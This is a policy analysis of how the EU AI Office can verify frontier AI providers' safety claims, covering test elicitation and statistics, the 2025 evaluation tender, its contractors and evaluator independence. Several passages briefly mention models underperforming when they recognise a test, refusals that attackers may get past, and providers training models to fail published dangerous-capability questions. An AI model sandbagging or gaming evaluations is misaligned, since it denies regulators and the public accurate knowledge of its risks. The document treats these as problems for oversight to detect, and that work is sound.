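After release, the provider must give additional independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model is similarly safe. The provider may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the chapter's conditions, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* calls for more detailed guidance on evaluation before and after release, and for stronger legal protection of evaluators.

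### A claim about biological weapons

An invented case shows how much the Office can learn from reading a provider's Model Report. The provider concludes that its new model gives novices no serious help with a biological weapon. It cites a virology question set on which the model scored below experts, and an uplift study in which 4 of 20 people completed a harmless stand-in task with a search engine and 6 of 20 completed it with the model.

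Officials can first compare the tests with the provider's own scenario. If the scenario is a novice who spends weeks recovering from failed laboratory steps, exam questions are weak evidence. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "validity" for whether a test measures what its users want to know. Officials should also check whether a model scored low because it lacks the knowledge or only because it refused to answer, since an attacker may get past refusals.

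Officials can also partly judge elicitation from the report, which must describe how the provider elicited the model's capabilities. From that description, they should be able to learn which version the provider used, what tools the model had and how many attempts it was allowed. The number of attempts matters a great deal, because a model that solves a task in 10% of independent attempts will solve it at least once in five attempts about 41% of the time. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found published CBRN results from tests that allowed five attempts, so the Office could fairly ask why another provider had allowed only one.

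The random samples can reveal that a low score came from refusals or software faults, but five samples may miss these problems. If a fifth of the runs were spoiled this way, there would be about a one-in-three chance that none of the five samples showed it. The provider also draws the samples itself, which is a good reason for the Office to use its right to ask for more.

The uplift study has a worse problem because it had only 20 people in each group. It found an uplift of 10 percentage points, but the approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −17 to +37 points, so the result is compatible with the model being useless and with it nearly tripling the success rate. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 2 to 18 points, and the provider could no longer describe the result as no effect. Raza and colleagues want every score to be reported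 with such an interval. The Code lists sample size and statistical power among the ways of showing that a test is sound.

Missing results are harder to spot, but officials can look for tests that appear in the provider's Framework, an earlier Model Report or an external evaluator's report and are absent from the current Model Report. A reporting standard would help, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites one for this field, STREAM (ChemBio), which McCaslin, Alaga and others published in 2025.

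All of this can show that the evidence is too weak for the conclusion, but not that the conclusion is false. Someone has to test the model to learn whether a more skilled attacker would get more out of it with better prompts, more attempts or extra training on biology. Testing is also needed to learn whether the safeguards survive attacks the provider didn't think of, and whether the model underperforms when it recognises a test. Reading also won't uncover a test that the provider ran but never mentioned.

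The Office could start by running the same virology questions on the version without safeguards and allowing more attempts, instead of beginning with a new uplift study, which could take months. A sharp rise in the score would cast doubt on the provider's conclusion. Otherwise, the Office would have some reason to believe it.

### The argument over self-assessment

There are good reasons to let providers test first. They have the weights, the training records and the unreleased versions, and they employ far more people who can draw out a model's capabilities than the AI Office does. They can also test during training, when the Office may not know what the model looks like. The European Commission defends a version of this approach in its answers on the Code. When it enforces the rules on signatories, it will focus on whether they follow the Code, and it trusts them more because they are open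 about what they do. The lobby-register paper goes further and argues that providers should choose the methods that suit their model, because fixed requirements would soon be out of date.

Providers also bear the legal risk, since the Commission can fine them for failing to evaluate a model properly. A fine for a false statement in a Model Report is less certain, because the Act specifically penalises wrong answers to a formal request for information, and a Model Report submitted under the Code is probably not such an answer. To be sure of a penalty, the Office might have to request the same information again under Article 91.

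Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, argue against relying on companies' own evidence. They point out that the AI Act requires extensive documentation but leaves test protocols, red-teaming logs and the conditions of access largely under providers' control. They expect "proxy compliance", in which a company meets the visible requirement but does less than it should about the actual harm.

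Their argument rests on a mathematical model of a company, its business customers and a regulator that can punish only what it can prove. Short of eliminating the harm entirely, the company's effort to reduce it is

e* = (λF / k) × (H + Δ)

where λF is the scale of the penalties and k the cost of reducing harm. H is the company's exposure through its own disclosures and its customers' monitoring, and Δ its exposure through independent audits. If customers can't easily switch to another supplier, they have little reason to monitor, so H falls. With no audits either, the company does little. In the authors' worked example, the probability of harm starts at 0.60. The company reduces it to 0.37 when customers are locked in and nobody audits, and to 0.27 when customers can switch more easily. Adding independent audits to easier switching brings it to zero.

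These numbers illustrate the assumptions and are not real-world measurements. The model also fits ordinary business software better than a rare catastrophe, which customers would not notice by monitoring. But that makes the point about audits stronger for systemic risks, because customers can put less pressure on the company.

The incentive problem also shows in grades from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The best grade for risk assessment was a C+, given to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute also found that even the leading companies were retreating from earlier safety commitments. xAI and Mistral have signed the Code but got a D− and an F, while Meta, which has not signed, got a D+. The institute campaigns for stricter rules and uses its own criteria rather than the Code's, so the grades do not show that any company has broken the Code,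 but they suggest that signing it is a poor guide to how well a company tests.

It seems right for providers to do most of the testing, since no regulator could match a leading provider's access and staff across every risk. But the Office probably shouldn't rely on them for the claims that matter most. It doesn't need to match their resources, because repeating a few decisive tests with better elicitation, on models and at times the provider can't predict, would make it risky to submit a weak report. External evaluators help, and Partnership on AI considers independent evaluation necessary for wider trust in the results, but under the Code the provider still chooses the evaluators.

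### Who signed, and how the Office supervises the rest

Most of the leading laboratories have signed the Code. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. The original list had about 26 companies, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Signatories may withdraw at any time, but none of the large companies Newswav named has left.

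Meta has not signed any part of the Code. According to Newswav, the company said that the rules would hold back innovation and that Europe was taking the wrong approach to AI. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list of signatories either.

The Commission promised not to treat signatories as having broken the Code just because they had not implemented all of it immediately. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The AI Office chairs a Signatory Taskforce, where signatories discuss how to apply the Code. The taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, dealt partly with model safety and systemic risk, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

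A provider that has not signed the Code has the same duties under Article 55 as a signatory, but no agreed way to show that it meets them. It must report its measures to the Office and explain why they are sufficient. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares these measures with the Code. It also warns non-signatories that they may face more requests for information and for access to evaluate their models, because the Office will know less about them. Christoph notes that the Office can demand model reports from any provider. But a non-signatory has not promised to deliver one by the day of release, so the Office has to know what to ask for and when.

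Officials who are reconstructing what Meta would have put in a Model Report are unavailable to check the reports from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the Office should concentrate its limited staff on the few providers with the most capable models. Most of those providers have signed the Code. If a non-signatory publishes its model's weights, the Office can at least download the model and test it without asking for access.

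### What the public can read

No provider appears to have published the full Model Report it gave to the AI Office, and the Code does not require providers to do so. It requires them to publish a summary, with high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Providers may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They do not have to publish a summary for models that count as similarly safe.

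The closest public documents to Model Reports are system cards, the reports on testing that companies publish with new models. A talk hosted by FAR.AI, *The EU Code of Practice*, describes Model Reports as basically system cards for the AI Office. Google DeepMind, for example, published a report on Gemini 3 Pro under its own safety framework in 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) records that OpenAI has promised to publish the scope of its tests, the results for each category of risk it tracks and its reasons for releasing a model, although it may redact or summarise them. Partnership on AI wants future versions of the Code to specify when providers should publish their summaries and what the summaries should contain. For now, an outside researcher who doubts a claim about biological weapons usually has to work from what the company chose to publish and, unlike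 the Office, has no right to further samples.

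## The €9.08 million tender of 2025

In 2025 the AI Office opened a tender for the help its small AI Safety unit would need to check a Model Report with its own tests. The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety* (EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032), covers support for monitoring providers and, above all, for assessing the risks that general-purpose models pose at EU level.

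The Commission announced the tender in April 2025 but did not yet take bids. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) described the procedure as open on 2 May. This seems to have been premature, because the Future of Life Institute wrote shortly afterwards that the Office would "soon" be looking for contractors. The call came out on 10 July, the same day as the Code of Practice, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), an entry on the Romanian tender website licitatia.ro. Werner's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) gave the deadline as 16:00 on 25 August. Bidders therefore had less than seven weeks to find partners and write an offer, although anyone who noticed the April announcement could have started earlier.

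Wired-Gov's *Dispatch from Brussels* (2025) reports that the money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology. So it probably doesn't come out of the budget for the Office's own staff.

### Six lots

Organisations could bid for each of the six lots separately. SamuelK (2025), who works in procurement support, listed the lots' values on the forum LessWrong in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*. The yearly figures below assume that all six contracts run for three years, the term the winners of the CBRN lot have given for their contract.

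| Lot | Maximum value | Per year over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1. CBRN risks | €1.8 million | €0.60 million |
| 2. Cyber offence | €2.0 million | €0.67 million |
| 3. Loss of control | €1.8 million | €0.60 million |
| 4. Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | €0.40 million |
| 5. Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million | €0.40 million |
| 6. Agentic evaluation interface | €1.08 million | €0.36 million |
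| Total | €9.08 million | €3.03 million |

The total matches the figure the Future of Life Institute gave in spring, but licitatia.ro lists the estimated value of the July call as €9.33 million. SamuelK's post links to a notice that appears from its number to date from April, so the Commission may have added €250,000 to one or more lots between then and July. The difference is less than 3% and doesn't change the comparisons below.

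The first four lots match the four risks that the Code's safety chapter requires every signatory to assess. The fifth covers wider social harms such as bias, discrimination, threats to freedom of speech and damage to health. The Code does not require every signatory to assess these, so the Office may have tests for risks on which some providers send it no results.

### What the first five contractors deliver

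The first five lots share a list of tasks that vary in scope by lot. The work begins with workshops in which the contractor and the AI Office build a risk model, write scenarios and set thresholds.

As an invented example, suppose the scenario is a criminal group with little expertise attacking a hospital. The risk model breaks the attack into steps, such as getting into the network, taking over an administrator's account and encrypting the patient records, and estimates where such groups usually fail. If they usually fail at the second step, the threshold might be that a model completes that step without human help in half of its attempts, and a test would have to measure how often it does so.

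Thresholds may be the most important product of the workshops. Under the Code, each provider defines its own risk tiers, and without an independent standard the Office can only check whether the provider has kept to them. With its own thresholds, the Office can also argue that a provider has set a tier too high.

The contractors then develop new tests that are private to the Commission and fit existing public tests into the risk framework. SecureBio (2026), a member of the consortium that won the CBRN lot, plans to use established tests such as its Virology Capabilities Test and to write new ones for scenarios that existing tests do not cover. Adopting existing tests is cheaper and lets the Office compare its results with those that providers and researchers have already reported.

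Each contractor also writes a reference procedure and a reporting template for assessing risks with these tests. The procedure would presumably specify details that affect the score, including the number of attempts, the tools available to the model and how refusals are treated. Without it, two contractors could run the same test on the same model and reach different conclusions.

The Office can order red-teaming, uplift studies and other complex evaluations. The contractors also brief it regularly on new models, sources of risk, elicitation techniques, safeguards and incidents. The briefings on elicitation could matter as much as the tests, because a test written in 2026 will understate a model's abilities in 2028 if officials still run it with 2026 methods.

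### The interface for testing agents

Lot 6 supplies software, support with cloud infrastructure and a methodology for running many kinds of benchmark. It focuses on complex tasks in which the model acts as an agent, meaning that it works through many steps, for instance by using a browser or typing commands into an operating system.

A question set needs little more than a way to send questions and score the answers, but the hospital test needs a simulated network, a connection through which the model can issue commands, limits that keep it inside the simulation, a record of everything it does, and a way to reset the network before every attempt. If each of the other contractors built this separately, the Office would have to maintain five systems, and a difference between two models' scores might only reflect different software. With a common interface, officials could in principle rerun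 a contractor's test themselves when a new model comes out.

That would do more for the Office's independence than any single test result, but it makes Lots 2 and 3 depend heavily on Lot 6, because tests of hacking and autonomous behaviour mostly involve agents. A delay in Lot 6, the smallest lot, could hold up both. At €0.36 million a year, Lot 6 also looks too small to pay for a secure cluster for running frontier models from their weights, so the Office will probably test most models on their providers' machines.

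### Why the tests have to be private

A model may score well on a public benchmark because it memorised the answers in training. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bench-2-CoP* that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 confirmed training on data from two public sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH. When a benchmark tests for dangerous capabilities, a provider may instead be tempted to lower the score. It could train the model to refuse or fail the published questions while leaving the underlying ability intact. Using questions the provider has never seen prevents both problems.

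*Bench-2-CoP*, which appeared in August 2025 while the tender was open, mainly measures how far public benchmarks cover what providers should evaluate under the Code. It examines five widely used benchmarks, chosen after a review of public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google. It also includes Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of questions by experts, to see whether its coverage is any better. The six sets contain 194,955 questions.

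A language model then compared every question with the Code's lists of 13 capabilities (what a model can do) and nine propensities (how it tends to behave). Three candidates for this task were tested on 597 questions that human experts had labelled. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the experts' labels most closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement).

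| What the questions test | Number out of 194,955 |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state false information as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

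The authors also grouped the categories under the Code's four compulsory risks, and assigned 88.2% of the questions to harmful manipulation, 1.7% to CBRN, 0.8% to cyber offence and 0.4% to loss of control. These percentages overstate how well the benchmarks cover the risks. Almost all the manipulation questions are about hallucination and bias, and only 642 test whether a model can manipulate or deceive anyone. Of the 844 questions under loss of control, all but 31 belong to a category called misalignment, which consists mostly of exam questions about ethical theories.

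The study covers only general benchmarks and leaves out specialised tests of dangerous capabilities, even though its own survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic use one from SecureBio. The zeros therefore mean only that general benchmarks don't test for these capabilities. The check on the judge, Gemini, also provides little evidence about the rarest categories. If only 17 of the 194,955 questions concern CBRN, a sample of 597 would probably contain none, so nobody knows how reliably Gemini recognises such a question.

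Even so, the gap is too wide for a moderate error rate to close. The popular benchmarks would not have met the Office's needs, so it was right to pay for new tests. The study also casts some doubt on how the Commission divided the money. Lot 3 gets the same €1.8 million as Lot 1, but the CBRN contractors can start from established biology tests, while the contractor for loss of control has to cover capabilities that the popular benchmarks have no questions about.

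Private tests have drawbacks too. Outside researchers can't check them for errors, and a provider that faces a restriction because of a test will want to see the questions. The tests also become less secret each time they are used, unless the Commission makes the provider switch off its logs during the tests.

### What €3 million a year buys

Assuming a specialist costs a contractor €150,000 a year including overheads, which may be low, the whole tender would pay for about 20 people. That would add substantially to the 27 technology specialists the Office had recruited in its first two rounds. The CBRN lot would pay for four people to run workshops, write and maintain tests in four fields of science, do red-teaming and brief the Commission.

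The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) buys similar work through its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose notices give a rough idea of prices. Conversions here assume €1.15 to the pound.

DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* (2024) estimated the value of 12 months of work on chemistry and biology evaluations at £950,000 (about €1.1 million). This is nearly twice the yearly budget of the EU's CBRN lot, which must also cover radiological and nuclear threats. A later notice, apparently for the same contract, lists the same total for a supplier to write questions and grading rubrics and provide expert baselines for AISI. AISI also paid £400,000 for a separate suite of automated benchmarks in chemistry and biology.

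DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records a contract worth £5 million (about €5.8 million), twice the initial estimate. The nearest EU equivalents, Lots 2 and 3, total €3.8 million. The UK notice does not state how long the contract lasts, so the gap in yearly spending could be larger or smaller than the gap in total value.

The UK has also spent money faster. DSIT (2025) awarded £2.3 million (about €2.6 million) for a fund to obtain outside evaluations, under a contract that ran for just over five months. The EU tender provides close to that amount in a year. In January 2025, DSIT's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025) described a possible larger arrangement for frontier AI research services, indicatively valued at £19.5 million (about €22 million) over three years. This would have been about two and a half times the EU tender,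 but DSIT was only gauging suppliers' interest and had not committed to buying anything.

The cost of uplift studies shows most clearly how tight the EU budget is. DSIT's *Human Uplift Studies* describes a randomised trial in which people with varying levels of expertise carry out a laboratory task, to test whether language models make synthetic biology accessible to non-experts. DSIT paid Imperial College Projects £210,281 (about €240,000) for it. One such study would take 40% of the CBRN lot's annual budget, and the lot's entire budget would pay for seven if the contractor did nothing else. In cyber, DSIT's *Human Uplift Studies (HUS)* records £692,955 (about €0.8 million) for a series of studies by RAND Europe, which is more than Lot 2's annual budget for all its tasks.

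Participants account for much of the expense. In September 2025 DSIT (2025) published the award of a £5 million contract to supply them for about 20 uplift studies and 20 to 40 studies of AI's effects on people. AISI expected each uplift study to have an average of 200 participants, for about four hours each. The contract works out at roughly £80,000 to £125,000 per study, excluding the cost of designing the experiment and analysing the results.

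Even a study of 200 people could be too small to show whether a model makes a difference. With 100 people in each group and the success rates from the earlier example about biological weapons, the 95% confidence interval for the uplift would run from about −2 to +22 points, which includes zero.

The CBRN contractors can probably afford two or three uplift studies in three years alongside their other work. The Office will have to save them for the models and claims that worry it most, and rely on automated tests for the rest. This limit matters less because a good automated test is expensive to develop but costs little to run again on the next model. The EU still compares worse with the UK than the contract values suggest, since AISI buys outside work to supplement a much larger technical team of its own.

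### Who could bid, and who did

SamuelK wrote his post because he thought the wrong organisations would win the tender. In his experience, EU AI tenders worth millions go to the same consultancies, which know the paperwork "inside out" but know little about the issues, while AI safety organisations don't apply. He gives no figures on who bids. He works for a company that helps bidders and gains from having more of them, although he offered his help free of charge.

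The conditions he describes would deter small specialist groups. Companies, non-profits and universities could all bid, but they needed at least one significant reference project. As a rule of thumb, he advised organisations with fewer than 15 people to find a partner, and thought those with 15 to 50 might manage alone. Many groups that test frontier models are young and small. A large consultancy can more easily spare staff for several weeks to write an offer that may fail.

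According to a GPT summary of the tender documents that SamuelK passed on, whether an organisation from outside the EU could bid depended on its country. According to the same summary, these country rules did not apply to subcontractors, who only had to pass the checks on sanctions and exclusion. A chatbot's summary is weak evidence on a legal point, but if it is right, the Office could use a subcontract to get the British and American expertise that its citizenship rule prevents it from hiring.

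The UK's experience suggests that small organisations will compete for such work. DSIT received 18 bids for its cyber and autonomy contract, 13 of them from small and medium-sized enterprises, and weighted quality at 70%, price at 20% and social value at 10%. Rethink Priorities UK, a small organisation, won. SamuelK's fear did not come true for the CBRN lot in Brussels either. FAR.AI, a non-profit founded in 2022 that researches AI safety, leads the winning consortium, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026).

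## The contracted evaluators and their work since January 2026

FAR.AI has two partners in the CBRN consortium. SecureBio assesses biological threats, and SaferAI works on AI governance and risk modelling. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* also lists three subcontractors. GovAI models threats, Nemesys Insights contributes expertise on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and Equistamp does the engineering for evaluations. None of them is a large general consultancy.

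The lot on sociotechnical risks comes closer to what SamuelK expected. It went to Technopolis Group, a policy consultancy that had already helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice, and that experience may have helped it win. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) lists TNO, Algorithm Audit, WIK-Consult and Spark as its collaborators, along with academics from Leiden and Oxford. A consultancy is a less worrying choice here than it would be for biology or hacking, because assessing discrimination and threats to free speech requires lawyers and social scientists as much as people who can test models.

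Two American organisations are working on loss of control. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, investigates whether AI could cause catastrophic harm, and Epoch AI tracks AI developments. The Commission "quietly hired" them late in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026), which relied on procurement records. The article does not make clear whether they belong to one consortium or which of them leads it. It also mentions a contract with Equistamp without linking it to a particular risk. This could be Equistamp's CBRN subcontract or a second role in another lot.

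| Lot | Known contractors |
|---|---|
| 1. CBRN risks | FAR.AI (leader), SecureBio, SaferAI; subcontractors GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp |
| 2. Cyber offence | Not known |
| 3. Loss of control | METR and Epoch AI; leader not known |
| 4. Harmful manipulation | FAR.AI as a subcontractor for red-teaming; leader not known |
| 5. Sociotechnical risks | Technopolis Group (leader), TNO, Algorithm Audit, WIK-Consult, Spark, academics from Leiden and Oxford |
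| 6. Agentic evaluation interface | Not known |

Neither the winners' statements nor The Irish Times name the leaders of Lots 2, 4 and 6. The missing information matters most for Lot 6, because the tests of hacking and autonomous behaviour will probably run on Lot 6 software.

### What the contractors have promised

Technopolis held its first meeting with the Commission in January 2026 and will work until the end of 2028. FAR.AI and SecureBio announced their three-year contract in early February. The contractors therefore had about half a year before the Commission's enforcement powers began, and by early October 2026 they were about a quarter of the way through their contracts.

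FAR.AI has promised to produce threat models, build benchmarks for the scenarios they identify, and assess frontier models. It will also help standardise how the Office reports CBRN risks. Technopolis will set up regular reporting on risks, carry out evaluations at the Office's request, and design a "technical compliance toolkit", which it doesn't explain further.

SecureBio says its share of the work is to supply established and new biology tests, compare models with human experts, and build infrastructure so that evaluations run the same way each time. This infrastructure could duplicate part of Lot 6 unless the two contractors agree early on a common format.

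None of the announcements gives a date for the first workshop, test or report. SecureBio can hand over its existing tests quickly, but new ones should come only after the workshops have produced scenarios. In August 2026, the Office was therefore probably better prepared to test for biological risks than for loss of control, for which it had fewer established tests to adopt. Outsiders may never be able to check this, because the new tests are private to the Commission and the contractors brief officials rather than the public.

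The budget also limits how much of the contractors' attention the Office gets. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimates that METR could use around $5 million in 2026 for each of its main lines of work. The entire loss-of-control lot pays about €0.6 million a year (roughly $0.7 million), and METR apparently shares it with Epoch AI. The Office is buying access to work that METR does mostly for other reasons and with other funding. That is good value, but METR's own priorities will shape most of what the Office learns.

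### What a virology score can show

SecureBio names only one test, its Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory work with viruses. If this is the SecureBio test that Prandi and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic were using, officials can check a provider's claim directly by running the same questions with better elicitation. Officials will still need the new tests, which the providers have not seen.

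A model's score on such a test means little until people have answered the same questions. A score of 45% is impressive if specialists get 20%, but not if they get 80%. SecureBio has therefore promised "human baselining".

Evaluators can easily get a baseline wrong. The model will look better than it is if the specialists answer from memory while it can search the web, or if they have to answer outside their own field. A specialist in plant viruses, for example, may know little about growing human ones. Specialists who are paid a flat fee may also hurry.

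The number of experts and questions also matters. In a hypothetical 300-question test, a model gets 45% right and 30 specialists average 40%, with a standard deviation of 15 points between them. The standard error of the model's score is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 300), or 2.9 points, and that of the specialists' average is 15 / √30, or 2.7 points. The standard error of the difference is √(2.9² + 2.7²), or about 4 points. The model leads by 5 points, but the 95% confidence interval for that lead runs from roughly −3 to +13, so the Office could not claim that the model beats the specialists. If the model had scored 55%, the interval would run from about 7 to 23 points, and the Office could make that claim.

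Even a clear lead would not show that the model makes an attack likely. A person who gets good written advice still needs materials, time and manual skill, and has to complete every other stage of the plan, so the risk model has to connect the score to the harm.

Suppose a plan has five independent steps and a novice has a 30% chance of completing each. The novice's chance of completing all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If a model raises the chance at one step to 60%, the overall chance doubles to 0.49%. If it raises the chance to 60% at every step, the overall chance is 7.8%, 32 times as high as without the model. A virology test mainly measures help with laboratory problems, so a high score is compatible with either result. The Office would need other tests, or an uplift study, to determine which applies.

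A low score is easier to interpret, provided the testers have removed the safeguards and elicited the model's abilities well. A model that then can't answer questions about failed experiments is unlikely to guide a novice through them. The test is therefore better suited to clearing a model than to proving it dangerous. Once all the leading models score far above the specialists, the test will no longer clear any of them, and the Office will have to rely on harder ones.

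### How a test becomes evidence

The provider in the earlier example claimed that its model gives novices no serious help with a biological weapon. To challenge that claim under Article 92, the Office would need a scenario and a threshold before it had a score. The scenario might be a novice who keeps failing at the same laboratory step, and the threshold might be the average score of specialists. Officials and contractors should agree on both in a workshop well before the model comes out. If they chose the threshold afterwards, the provider could argue that they had picked it to get the result they wanted.

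Officials could first try the questions on the public version of the model, through an ordinary customer account. This would probably count as monitoring and need no formal decision. A striking score could justify opening an evaluation, but the Commission would still need to carry out that evaluation before it could demand measures to mitigate a risk.

The Office can request access once it has consulted the AI Board. It may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider about the provider's own tests and safeguards, according to the text of Article 92 on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The request must include the legal basis, purpose, reasons, deadline and fines for refusing.

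The European Commission's implementing regulation also requires access to be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, so the Office has to know which tests it wants to run before it requests access. An API would be enough for the virology questions alone. The Office would need a stronger justification to request a version of the model without safeguards, and an even stronger one to request the weights, so the provider may well object that the request is excessive.

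In February 2026, the Office co-authored a paper in *Science* on how much testing is enough, with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house scientific service. According to the Joint Research Centre's *New paper in Science* (2026), the paper is about how evaluations can provide meaningful information about risks without imposing an excessive burden. A published method would help the Office defend its request, especially if it had used the same method for other providers.

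The contractors may have little practice with the deeper forms of access. The Future of Life Institute (2026) wrote in its comments on the draft regulation that outside evaluators usually work through an API, so they can't examine the model's weights, its activations (the signals inside it as it answers) or its gradients (which show how small changes to the weights would alter its output). The institute argued that this weakens both the evaluations and other people's confidence in them. The final regulation gives the Commission the right to request much deeper access, but a team that has only tested models through an API will need time to learn to use it.

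The testers then run the questions on the version the Office has specified, following the reference procedure from the tender. They have to keep the transcripts and mark the model's answers by the same standard as the specialists' answers. Otherwise the provider could dismiss a high score as generous marking.

A score well above the threshold can indicate that officials need to act, but they still have to decide how, and the contractor's report has no legal effect by itself. They might find that the safeguards on the public version hold up well enough, or they might ask the provider for stronger ones, accept a commitment from it, or order an uplift study because the score leaves too much uncertain.

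If the case leads to a proposed fine, the provider can ask to see the file, which could compromise private tests. The Commission has to give the provider every document mentioned in its preliminary findings, but may redact confidential parts. A limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts hired by the provider can normally see the whole file unredacted. They may not share it with the provider's staff, and the Commission can make them read it on its premises. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document if disclosure would do too much harm to whoever submitted it. This might apply to a contractor whose test would lose its value.

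The Commission might argue that its private test questions are internal documents, which are exempt from access. But a court may give little weight to a score if nobody on the provider's side could examine the questions. It would be safer to show the questions to the provider's outside experts and then stop using them. Each fine would then use up test questions as well as staff time. The provider's experts would also come from much the same small group as the Commission's evaluators. These experts must tell the Commission if they go to work for the provider or one of its competitors during the investigation or in the three years after it ends.

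### Contractors are not automatically appointed experts

In its tender notice, the European Commission sought "technical assistance" with monitoring and risk assessment. Winning one of the tender's lots does not make an organisation an independent expert under Article 92, because the Commission appoints those experts separately to evaluate models on its behalf. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess their independence and security arrangements. The expert must declare their interests and commit to confidentiality.

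The Commission could try to save time by treating the 2025 tender as the selection procedure, since public procurement is one of the three routes to an appointment and the notice cites Article 92 among the tasks for which the Office needs support. But the Commission opened the tender a year before it adopted the regulation, and a provider facing a fine would look for this kind of weakness. A separate appointment for each case would be slower but easier to defend.

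An appointment may often be unnecessary, because the Office can run a contractor's tests itself without giving the contractor's staff access to the model. An appointment is probably necessary when the staff do need access, for instance when FAR.AI's red-teamers work on a version without safeguards that the provider was obliged to hand over. The number of appointments will depend largely on whether the Office's own specialists can run the tests, which in turn depends on whether Lot 6 delivers an interface they can use.

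### Ties to the companies

METR is the clearest example of how difficult independence is in this field. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, according to The Irish Times. In its November 2025 progress report, METR announced that it would "partner with AI companies" on periodic assessments of the risk of losing control of their models, which is also the subject of Lot 3.

In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, according to METR's summary of its first *Frontier Risk Report*. METR could read the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they answer. It also reviewed evidence that the companies had not made public and wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the public report.

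METR may therefore know more about these companies' unreleased models than the AI Office does, and may not be free to share what it knows. Its research also depends on the companies' goodwill, and if it helped the Commission restrict a model, the developer might not give it access again. This is a more serious conflict than taking a fee from them would be, because METR could replace the money from a lost client, but only the developer can give it access to an unreleased model.

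However, METR has learned from this work how to test such models, and the Office would gain little from hiring someone without that experience. Few people outside the companies have tested frontier models in any depth, and hardly anyone can do so before release without an agreement with a developer. A rule against all such ties would exclude many of the best testers and leave the Office with evaluators whose work the providers could easily challenge. This is a good argument for allowing some ties, but a much weaker one for letting an organisation judge a company on which its own research depends.

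The regulation allows for such distinctions, since an expert's recent contracts with providers count in the assessment of independence but do not rule the expert out. It covers contracts in general, so an unpaid access agreement could count as well as paid consultancy. Contracts with a competitor also matter, since an evaluator might gain from a bad result for a client's rival. The Commission must also take into account earlier appointments to conduct evaluations for it. The regulation gives no reason for this, but an expert who relies on such appointments for income could become reluctant to disappoint the officials who make them.

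The Office could sensibly divide the work by how much judgement it involves and who can check it. An organisation with ties to providers can write questions and procedures, because officials and other experts can review them before anyone uses them. It is harder to check whether a red team tried hard enough, so for that work the Office should prefer people with no recent tie to the provider concerned. The usual solution, excluding an evaluator only from cases about its own partners, would be of little use for METR, which has worked with most of the leading American developers.

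SecureBio has a different kind of tie, an earlier contract for biological evaluations with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The EU benefits from what SecureBio learned in that work. But most of the providers that the Commission might restrict are American, and a contractor with both EU and US clients could come under pressure if the EU and the US government disagreed about a model. The regulation's list of factors to consider includes providers but not other governments.

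Some contractors also hold strong public views. SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its enforcement powers early, helps build the CBRN risk models and thresholds that enforcement may rely on. METR's head, Beth Barnes, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that "you should freak out" about the risks from AI. A provider could argue that such organisations would set thresholds too low. An evaluator who had publicly dismissed the risks could likewise be accused of setting them too high.

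The regulation's list of circumstances does not include opinions, and it would be unwise to add them. People who have studied a risk for years usually have a view on it, and a view is easier to allow for than a hidden commercial interest. SaferAI's double role still deserves some care, because setting a threshold takes more judgement than marking an answer. The Office could reduce the problem by asking people outside the consortium to review the thresholds and by publishing the reasons for them, leaving out details that might help an attacker.

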